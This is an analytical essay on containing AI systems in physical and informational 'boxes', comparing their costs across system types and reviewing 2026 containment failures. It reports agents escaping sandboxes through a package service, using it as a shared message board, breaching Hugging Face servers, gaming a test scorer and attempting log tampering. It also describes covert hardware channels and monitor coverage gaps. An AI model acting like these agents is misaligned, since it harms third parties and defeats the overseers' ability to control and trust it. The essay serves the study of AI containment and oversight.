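Critics can reply that these other layers are no more reliable than the box. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot test a model in every situation, that models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. In 2026 outside reviewers found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The company says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the reviewers have not verified this.

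A monitor also misses failures in runs it doesn't cover. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the reviewers estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent activity from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If the monitor in the invented example watched only 75% of runs, it would catch 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of failures, and the chance of an uncaught failure in 1,000 runs would rise from 10% to 28%. That chance would be higher still if the system could tell which runs were unmonitored. The reviewers examined the monitoring as it stood by 21 July, and OpenAI has since extended it.

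These weaknesses are a good reason not to replace a box with monitoring or alignment training, but a much weaker reason not to add them to it. Even a monitor that missed half of all box failures would reduce the chance of an uncaught failure from 63% to 39%, if it failed independently and its owners did not relax the box because they had a monitor.

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a layer before a model finds them. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors. They vary a model's tasks and surroundings to provoke misbehaviour, then check whether the safeguards would detect it. In these audits, some models tried to cross a sandbox's boundaries to recover lost data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also agreed in November to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether a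 model could work covertly against its developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.

Outside review is useful only if reviewers have enough access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. METR, one of the four organisations, still had only a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring more broadly.

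The case for several layers is strongest for systems that people can still understand and monitor. As systems become more capable, the layers are more likely to fail together, and adding another helps less. This is a reason to set limits in advance. In an essay of 30 November 2026, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, it wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

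## What each kind of box costs for different systems

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with two kinds of AI system that act: genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and sovereigns, which have open-ended authority to pursue broad goals. He considered boxing fully applicable to oracles, partly applicable to genies that work within a limited space, and inapplicable to sovereigns. An oracle can do its whole job through one narrow channel, but confining a sovereign to one would take away the open-ended authority that defines it.

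Most current AI products fall somewhere between an oracle and a genie. Boxing them takes money and time, but the main drawback is often that the system can no longer do some of its work. How much work is lost depends on how much the system needs from outside the box.

### A model that answers questions

A trained model that only answers questions needs electricity, cooling, and a way to receive questions and return answers. Its weights already contain what it learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is a 140-gigabyte file, which staff can carry into a locked room on a single drive. The main drawbacks of the air gap are then that users have to go to the terminal or send someone, and that the model has no information about events since its training.

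Stored web pages can fill some of this gap. OpenAI's ChatGPT has an offline search option that uses pages the company has already indexed and saved. According to OpenAI's guidance, this works for general research but not for tasks that need real-time information, guaranteed access to a particular web address, or evidence that would satisfy an auditor. If a page isn't in the collection, the user may have to upload it. ChatGPT itself is online, but staff could load a similar collection onto an isolated server. A chemist could use it to look up a boiling point, but not to check whether a supplier recalled a batch yesterday.

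An informational box is cheaper to set up, but a strict one makes answers much less useful. Suppose the chemist wants to know why a reaction failed, and there are 1,000 possible causes. With only yes-or-no answers, she may need ten questions, because nine can distinguish at most 2^9 = 512 causes. She also has to list all the causes herself first. An air gap doesn't restrict the answers, so a few users who can wait for news lose less with it than with a strict limit on answers, but it doesn't make the answers safer.

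### Anthropic's three designs for agents

A box that removes an agent's connection may also remove a tool the agent uses. Anthropic compares three of its products, each with a different informational box. Claude.ai is a chat service that can run code in a temporary container (a type of sandbox) on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code writes software in a sandbox on the user's computer. Claude Cowork does office work and runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

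| Product | Start-up overhead | What the user must understand | What a failure can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Starting a container | Nothing technical | The container on Anthropic's servers |
| Claude Code | Very little, since the sandbox is part of the operating system | The commands that the agent wants to run | The user's project folder |
| Claude Cowork | Starting a whole virtual machine | Nothing technical | The folder that the user shared |

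Anthropic describes the start-up overheads but gives no times, so the comparison indicates which boxes have more overhead but not how much more. The last column applies only if the box works and the user hasn't connected the agent to anything else.

Claude.ai exposes the least of the three but is also the most limited. It deletes its files after each session and cannot open anything on the user's computer. These limits don't matter to someone who wants a chart from a table of figures, but they would make the agent nearly useless to a developer with a project of several thousand files.

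### A coding agent on the user's machine

Claude Code needs the developer's files, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) and often the network. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or going online. These requests took a lot of the developer's attention, though almost no computing power. They also relied on the developer to recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic considered this reasonable for people who read such commands every day, but within weeks some users were paying less attention to the requests.

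Anthropic then added the sandbox. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Requests for permission fell by 84%. In this case the box made the product easier to use, because a fixed limit on what the agent could reach removed the need to ask about most individual actions.

The sandbox hinders work more when a task needs the network, because the developer must make an exception for the agent to install a software package or read an online manual. The default settings also let the agent read files outside the project, so if one of them contains a password, the network rule may be all that prevents the password from leaking. Anthropic's safer solution is to keep credentials out of the sandbox, but then the agent cannot log in to anything on the developer's behalf.

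Another model can take over some of the approvals. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a classifier to judge each command. The classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, so it rarely interrupts the work, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends using this mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

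An air gap would cut Claude Code off from its model, which runs on Anthropic's servers. A developer who wanted physical isolation could put a freely downloadable model on a disconnected computer and carry the code in and out. Even the 140-gigabyte model in the locked room would need more memory than most laptops have. The developer would probably have to accept a weaker model and would have to download every package in advance.

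### An office agent in a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is for people who may never have used a shell. Anthropic decided that they should not have to judge commands, so it needed a boundary that did not depend on their approval. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, where the code can access only the folders the user has shared. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that passes information to the model and carries out its decisions. This had a security advantage because no program outside the box could grant the agent an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the entire product stopped working, so the agent could not help the user find the fault.

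Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. The agent could then keep talking to the user after a failure. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach. That is plausible for code, but the loop also handles the model's output, and the virtual machine no longer contains the effects of a flaw in the loop.

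Anthropic also moved some of the agent's tools out of the virtual machine, where they were hard to inspect and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. A few also had to communicate with databases on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats these tools like any other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. Each of these changes solved a practical problem, but together they left much less of the product inside the box.

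The user can reduce the remaining risk by choosing whether the agent may only read shared files, read and change them but not delete them, or do all three. An agent that summarises contracts only needs to read them, so read-only access doesn't hinder its work. An agent that tidies a folder may need to delete duplicates, in which case its user has to accept the risk that it deletes the wrong file.

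Physical isolation would prevent an office agent from doing most of its work, which usually involves email, calendars and documents that colleagues are also editing. An isolated agent could still sort or summarise a folder that someone brought to it on a drive, but that person would then have to carry the results back and might find that a colleague had changed the originals in the meantime.

### What security software cannot see

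The virtual machine also had a drawback that Anthropic had not anticipated. Many companies install endpoint detection software on their staff's computers to look for signs of an attack. This software treats Claude Cowork's virtual machine as a single program and can't inspect what happens inside it, so the isolation that contains the agent also hides its activity from the company's security team.

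Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. If a team collects the logs once an hour, an agent that copies a folder in five minutes will usually have finished before anyone sees them. The lack of live monitoring could lead some companies to reject the product, because their rules require them to monitor every computer.

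An air gap creates a similar problem, because a company's central monitoring cannot reach a disconnected machine. The owners can put monitors inside the room, or use an outward data diode to send live records to a security team elsewhere. The diode adds a channel out, so anyone who reads the records is exposed to any text in them that the AI system wrote.

### OpenAI's offline world

A training run has no customers, but it can still be hard to isolate. During reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks. In OpenAI's example of editing a presentation, the model chooses an action and a cloud sandbox carries it out. Some tasks also need software packages. Before the July break-in at Hugging Face, even OpenAI sandboxes without internet access could get these from a package service that OpenAI hosted itself.

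A model that is learning to do research or use websites needs something to browse. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes an "offline world" built for this purpose. OpenAI indexed and stored copies of a large amount of web content, and agents search the index and open the copies instead of live pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but they can communicate only with authorised agents. A company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) shows that the offline world was already in use by September. The model that reached the internet that month found a way out of the offline world.

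Stored pages are a poor substitute for sites that respond to the user. A saved copy of a train-booking page can't check which seats are free, take payment or issue a ticket, so a developer has to build a simulation of the site. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) mentions simulated web environments as well as stored pages. Simulations take work to build, and a model that has practised only on them may do worse on real sites that behave differently.

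OpenAI says live internet access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". The exceptions include some tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it gave agents internet access in such a test because a real attacker would have it. Some of the agents then acted against real people, and the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most evaluations around the start of October, after tightening its internet controls and adding live monitoring. Removing internet access entirely would make these tests safer, but evaluators could then underestimate what an agent can do with it.

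### What OpenAI's safeguards cost

After the July break-in, OpenAI paused all work in its research clusters in which its most advanced models ran code or used tools with possible internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, much of the work on Astra, a forthcoming model, had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

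The only percentage in that August post is the 20% estimate for monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high. If a cluster ran only monitored work, every 100 units of work would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take 20/120, or about 17%, of the total. If only half the work needed monitoring, the share would be 10/110, or about 9%. OpenAI also says the overhead varies widely between tasks.

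This is the cost of monitoring the models. The August post gives no figure for isolating them, which took engineers' time and delayed research. eWeek reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the monitoring costs directly to customers, so the company would have to absorb them or spend less on something else.

The September breach caused another interruption. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Together with the two-week pause in the summer, that makes 25 days, or about 7% of a year, although the two pauses covered different work.

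Some of this delay occurred because OpenAI secured the box late and had to stop work that was already under way. A developer who built and tested a secure environment before starting would still have to do the engineering but would have fewer idle runs. We therefore can't infer much from the pauses about the cost of operating a box once it works.

Testing is a continuing cost. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens looking for weaknesses. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million. OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue these tests, since each new model may find weaknesses that earlier ones missed.

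### Why the training run still has cables

The offline world is an informational box. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July OpenAI kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who is allowed to log in). TechCentral.ie adds that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing depend on such connections.

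None of these services has to be outside. A company could run its own login and logging servers behind the air gap, as it could with a package store. It would have to duplicate each service, keep it updated and find staff to maintain it on site, which is expensive but technically possible.

Researchers are harder to move. According to InfoCom, an OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that an air gap would require research teams to work at the data centres. He also questioned whether the extra safety would justify the cost.

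Adler's objection is strongest if the air gap surrounds a single data centre. If it enclosed several sites, as the draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows, researchers could work from a guarded office in their own city, but the long links between sites would weaken the isolation. Researchers would also have to leave their phones outside and could not work from home. If 2,000 of them each lost half an hour a day to security checks and file transfers, the company would lose 1,000 hours of work daily, equal to 125 people working eight-hour days.

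The equipment would cost much less. MIRI estimated that shielding, filters and similar parts would cost at most about 0.5% of the price of the server racks. An air gap is therefore much more affordable for a small team that needs only a few machines than for a large research organisation.

Testing a single dangerous model is such a case. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes running the model on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or other computers. Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture told Alspach that air gaps were no longer really optional for such tests. Accenture sells security services, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The arrangement does avoid Adler's objection, because only the testers would have to be on site.

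### A model served from many data centres

A service offered to the public cannot operate behind an air gap, because its customers reach it over the internet. The company running it can still use some parts of a physical box, such as guards, locked rooms and shielding. The two-person rule drafted by Thiergart and colleagues would require 336 staff hours per site each week, or eight to nine full-time staff. For 20 sites that is about 170 people, which a large company could afford.

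A speed limit on outgoing data would be much less useful than in a locked room. Suppose that 100 million customers each receive 2,000 words a day, at six bytes a word. The answers then add up to

100,000,000 × 2,000 × 6 = 1.2 × 10^12 bytes

or 1.2 terabytes a day. A limit high enough for these answers would also let a one-terabyte file of weights leave in less than a day. The company could set a separate limit for each customer, but a thief with many accounts could add their limits together.

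Informational boxes work better for the code that the model runs. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that code in ChatGPT's container could not make general connections to the internet. It could install packages through OpenAI's selected sources, and a separate tool could fetch files from some public addresses. These restrictions have little effect on most people who want to analyse a spreadsheet, but they prevent the code from querying a live database.

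The container does not restrict what the model writes to customers. Limiting the model to yes-or-no answers would remove almost everything customers pay for, so the company has to rely on other safeguards for the answers.

### Robots

A robot needs to move and handle objects, so its physical box has to enclose its workspace as well as its computer. A welding arm can work inside a fenced cell with no network connection if its software runs on a computer in the cell. Such an arm corresponds to Bostrom's genie in a limited space. The fence takes up floor space and prevents people from working beside the arm. Parts and finished products must still move in and out of the cell, and a product with a hidden fault could do harm outside.

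A delivery robot cannot work in a cell because its job is to travel among people. Its owner could disconnect it from all networks, but it would have to carry a computer powerful enough to run its software and could not receive new orders on the way. Disconnecting it would prevent it from copying its software elsewhere, but not from running into someone.

For a robot controlled by an AI system, an informational box restricts the commands that reach the motors. A separate controller can limit the robot's speed, its force and the area it may enter, whatever the AI system requests. These limits can have little effect on output if the work is slow anyway. Requiring a person to approve each movement reduces output much more. If a robot makes one movement every six seconds and each approval adds five seconds, output falls from 600 movements an hour to about 327.

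Sending the robot's decisions to a remote computer also makes the robot less safe. At 1.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds means the robot travels 30 centimetres before it responds. Emergency stopping therefore has to work on the robot itself, even if the owner wants every other decision to pass through a monitored link.

### Who pays for isolation

Babcock and colleagues worried in 2016 that developers would not adopt containment that burdened them too much. Scott reports in *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face* that Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, called for air-gapped networks and stronger isolation after the breaches of summer 2026, but expected that companies would not pay for them "until they're forced to".

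There is a simple economic reason to expect this. Let C be the cost of a box, including any ground the company loses to competitors. Let L be the total harm from a breach, p the amount by which the box reduces the probability of a breach, and s the share of the harm that falls on the company. A company that considers only its own costs will buy the box if

C < s × p × L

In a hypothetical example, a box costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion breach by 10 percentage points, so it prevents an expected $100 million in harm. But if the company would bear only 30% of the harm, the box is worth only $30 million to the company, which will not buy it. Making the company liable for damage to others would increase s, its share of the harm. A rule requiring all developers to use the box would also reduce its cost, C, because none of them would fall behind the others.

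Adler similarly asked whether an air gap would be worthwhile for a company that adopted one alone. The events of autumn 2026 support his view and Biderman's only for physical boxes, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced an air gap. OpenAI moved its most advanced training offline and accepted delays, though no law required it to. InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Public breaches and concern about future ones were evidently enough to make the two competitors adopt stricter informational boxes.

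OpenAI also presents its restriction as temporary. Engadget reports that it will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company has not explained what improvements would be enough. A developer slowed by a box has a reason to set that standard low, particularly if competitors have already relaxed theirs.

### The six systems compared

| System | What it needs from outside | What a physical box takes away | What an informational box takes away | Is physical isolation possible? |
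|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering model | Questions and occasional updates | Remote access and current information | Detail, if answers must be short | Yes, at little cost for a few users |
| Coding agent on a user's machine | The user's files, a shell, software packages and usually a remote model | The remote model, online packages and manuals | Network access, unless the user makes an exception | Only with a model that runs on the same machine or inside the same enclosure |
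| Office agent in a virtual machine | Shared files, and often email, calendars and a remote model | Nearly all work that involves other people | Files outside the shared folder, and the security team's live view | Only with a local model and files that someone carries in |
| Training run with many agents | Tasks, packages, web content and researchers who change them | Outside services and remote work by researchers | Live websites | Yes, but researchers would have to work inside the enclosure |
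| Model served from many data centres | Questions from customers anywhere | The public service itself | Free network access for code that the model runs | No, though walls and guards can protect the hardware |
| Robot | Objects, room to move and sometimes remote computing | Work outside the enclosure and help from remote computers | Speed, force or range of movement | Yes in a fenced cell, but not in a street or a home |

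## Whether boxes held in 2026

In 2026, AI systems got past the limits on them at OpenAI, a UK government institute and a private testing company. A simple count of these escapes would be misleading, because only some of the systems had to break through a barrier. The cases differ in the kind of box, the part that failed and what the system was trying to do.

### The package service at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July worked in sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Software blocked the sandboxes from contacting the internet directly, and OpenAI intended most of the agents to be isolated from one another too. The box was therefore informational, and its allowlist in effect had one entry, a service called Artifactory that supplied software packages. Artifactory ran inside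 OpenAI's network but had its own internet connection for downloading those packages.

The events that led to the break-in began two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several tasks that agents could not complete with the tools they had. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach them through the Artifactory service, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to Artifactory, so they could leave notes without exploiting a software flaw. Other agents found the notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

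On 26 May agents found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. The service was already a storage channel in Lampson's sense, because agents that should have been separate could read what others had written, and now it was also a way out of the box. In late June agents gained administrator control of it. On 4 July they used it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline only then, although one of its teams had noticed the message board in late May.

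OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, closed the flaws it had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At most a day later, just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through Artifactory again. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The tests used ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, accounted for less of it.

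On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes and took control of the virtual machines beneath them. The second agent then tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory, a route that OpenAI had deliberately left open in those controls.

The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that were already exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours after entering the first server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By the end of 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

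On 19 July, an alert about other agents attacking OpenAI's own research network led the company to investigate. Hugging Face had announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

### Unsolved tasks and the scorer

The agents were mainly trying to do well on a test. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a hidden answer, called a flag. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

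(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents used the board more when it allowed them more reasoning. Both results fit its explanation that agents rarely gave up and turned to improper methods when proper ones failed.

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at the company's offices for a total of six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions from the published version, except where they note otherwise. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had developed a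 way of cheating that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days working together to trick the scorer into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

According to OpenAI, some agents read the published paper and code for ExploitGym after getting online. These indicated that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag, as well as whether the flag was right. Most of the agents already had the flag by then, but many kept attacking Hugging Face to try to pass the check on how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

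This is close to the Super Mario example that Babcock and colleagues gave in 2016, in which an AI has reason to leave the box just to get a higher score. It is also relevant to their requirement that a container protect its records. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the observed attempts at tampering changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Without intact logs, the investigators would have had much less evidence.

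The agents also influenced one another through the message board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was probably unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone in authority had approved. Other agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and refused to join. Better isolation between the agents might therefore have prevented some of the harm, even if the route to the internet had stayed open.

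OpenAI also found that the leaks had probably affected the research model itself, which had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. In one of the training runs that produced it, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on, and some earned a reward. A leak in a box used for training can therefore make the system better at finding other leaks, a danger that does not arise when a box is used only for testing.

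### The UK runs with internet access

The next case looks similar, but the agents were not blocked from the internet. From 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had agents act as hackers against simulated computer networks. It deliberately gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

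According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. These counts do not establish which model was more likely to misbehave, since that depends on how many runs each one had.

OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes the two actions by OpenAI's model. In one, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible, and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. Both times it was looking for a way into the simulated network, as it had been assigned to do. Neither action was necessary for that task, and the server did not work as intended. Willison quotes the institute as concluding that the agents' attempts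 failed and, as far as it knows, did no real-world harm.

These runs tested the agents' instructions. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but it did not cover how they could use the internet. According to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to take care when they might be dealing with real humans. The institute thought clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour.

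Unlike a box, an instruction works only if the system follows it. A rule that the system may send only yes or no is part of a box if operators enforce it, but if they merely ask the system to comply, they are relying on its training. The UK institute had not put a barrier between the agents and the internet, so its runs are evidence about how these models behave when they are not confined, and provide little evidence about how well a barrier would have worked.

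The result is mixed evidence about instructions. The institute found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. But if the true rate of runs with an unsanctioned action were 10 in 122 and the runs were independent, a set of 20 runs would have about an 82% chance of including at least one.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often models would compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in customers' versions. But even this improvement can fail with a large group of agents. If, for example, half of all agents would misbehave without it and 0.5% with it, about six agents in a group of 1,200 would still misbehave, and one is enough if it can tell the others what it has found.

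Monitoring limited the damage in the UK. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, though the evaluation had started three days earlier.

### Two configuration errors

A box can also fail because it was set up incorrectly. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told models in a hacking exercise that they had no internet access, but had mistakenly set up the environment with access. The name of the exercise's fictional target matched a real website's address. A model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details that it found to operate the site. OpenAI notes that this took neither a sophisticated escape nor an unknown flaw. Irregular also reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment.

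The model in Irregular's exercise was following its instructions, and the testers made the false statement about internet access. The case is not evidence that a correctly configured box would have failed.

The breach at OpenAI on 20 September is harder to dismiss because the company had already tightened security in its training environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool, which used stored pages, returned nothing useful. The agent tried to contact search engines directly and failed. It then found a misconfigured network service that was passing requests outside the environment, and used it to question a public chatbot.

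As in July, the direct route was closed but a supporting service was open, and the agent had a task it had not managed to finish with its approved tools. Monitors noticed quickly, but the system for stopping the run automatically failed, so a person had to cancel it. OpenAI has since blocked the route in two independent layers and has said it will not resume training that model.

### OpenAI's attack on its own box

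After the September breach, OpenAI tested its containment by attacking it (red-teaming) and published the results on 23 October. Teams of agents, using the company's models that were best at hacking, tried to reach an outside server, cross security boundaries inside the system and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

The conditions favoured the attackers. According to Diario TI, the agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and received code and configuration details that an agent in training would normally have to work out for itself. They also had a very large computing budget. TechCentral.ie reports that the models included the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber.

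The agents found many weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines. Almost every service OpenAI had left connected to the outside had flaws the agents could use. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that these flaws gave the agents "limited forms of internet access".

They also found that isolated machines can exchange messages through shared hardware, much as in Lampson's example of system load. Restricting network traffic cannot close such a covert channel, which can be useful even if it is slow. A 40-character note, about as long as the one that started OpenAI's message board, takes 320 bits at eight bits a character. At a hypothetical ten bits per second, it would arrive in about half a minute.

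OpenAI fixed the flaws it could, contributed repairs to shared projects such as the Linux operating system, and tightened its network restrictions. For the hardware channel, Engadget reports that the company added monitoring checks to detect models that try to collaborate. These checks do not remove the channel. Running the agents on separate machines would remove it, but would cost much more in hardware.

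ETV Bharat reports OpenAI's statement that the agents "found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity". This statement covers the box and the monitors together, so it would still be true if there were routes that were hard to use, or easy ones that would have set off an alarm. An alarm is enough only if someone stops the agent before it does serious harm, and the slow response in September showed that this is not guaranteed.

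The claim is still meaningful, since attackers with inside knowledge and a lot of computing power failed to find an easy, hidden way out. But OpenAI ran the test and reported the result itself, and it acknowledges that more powerful models may find weaknesses these agents missed.

### Bad boxes, or boxes as such?

The sandbox that failed in July had avoidable faults. Agents that should have been separate shared a login to a service where they could leave notes, and that service had an internet connection. OpenAI used monitors elsewhere to read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. One could argue that a properly configured sandbox would have held, so the break-in was OpenAI's failure and is little evidence about boxing.

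Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also criticizes the early July repair. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), he faults OpenAI for rebuilding the service without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. The criticism is fair, but fixing that flaw would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' use of a publicly known operating-system flaw to 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

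The argument also depends on what "properly configured" means. If it means free of known mistakes, the box would probably still have failed. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. The company closed the flaws it had found on 5 and 6 July, but the agents needed only one other flaw to get out. If "properly configured" also means free of unknown flaws, the box would have held, but its owners could not have known that it was free of them.

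Better design is a more useful standard than better configuration. OpenAI could have filled Artifactory, the package service, in advance and disconnected it from the internet. The same flaws would then have given the agents a message board but no path to Hugging Face, but researchers would have had to wait for new packages. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment.

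The main evidence against boxes as such is that OpenAI then spent months strengthening its containment, with a strong incentive to get it right, and its red-teaming agents still found flaws in nearly every service that had an outside connection. Other companies' boxes have a similar weakness. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* (2026) is by a member of a research team that presented seven escapes from sandboxes in popular programming tools. In each escape, the restricted agent's interaction with trusted software outside its sandbox broke the boundary.

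SC Media's commentary concludes that a boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. This is close to Lampson's rule about calling other programs. The rule is sound but hard to follow, because each useful service brings more software inside the boundary that may also have flaws.

A simple calculation suggests where the effort should go. Suppose that a box exposes k services and that each has an independent probability q of containing a flaw that the agents can find and use to get out. The probability that at least one does is

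1 − (1 − q)^k

The percentages in the table are invented.

| Services exposed | Chance of a usable flaw in each | Chance of at least one way out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |

Removing eight of the ten services reduces the risk more than halving the chance of a flaw in each one. More capable agents would find more of the flaws, so each remaining service would be more likely to have one they could find. The evidence from 2026 is therefore strongest against boxes with many live connections, even those built by competent people.

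Wijk and colleagues reported what the agents were doing as well as how they got out, and their findings give another reason to doubt that a stronger box is enough. A perfect box around the whole system would have protected Hugging Face, but hundreds of agents could still have worked together inside it to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI might have trusted the test results. This supports OpenAI's decision not to rely on sandboxing alone. Since the incident, the company has also begun rewarding models that recognise a broken task and stop, which addresses the reason the agents tried to get out.

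The July agents were also easy to notice, because they crashed a service and left their plans where investigators could read them. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the EA Forum, calls the incident a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last. If later systems leave less evidence, their owners will have fewer chances to discover a weak box before the weakness causes harm.

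### What the record implies for physical boxes

Each of these boxes had an internet connection that someone had installed deliberately or left in place by mistake, so none was physically isolated. The record of 2026 is therefore a test of informational boxes and only indirect evidence about physical ones.

| Case | Connection to the outside | What an air gap would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests in July | A package service that downloaded from the internet | The agents could not have reached Hugging Face, but could still have left each other notes |
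| UK runs | Live internet access, provided on purpose | The institute could not have run the test as designed |
| Irregular's exercise | A connection left open by mistake | The real website would have been out of reach |
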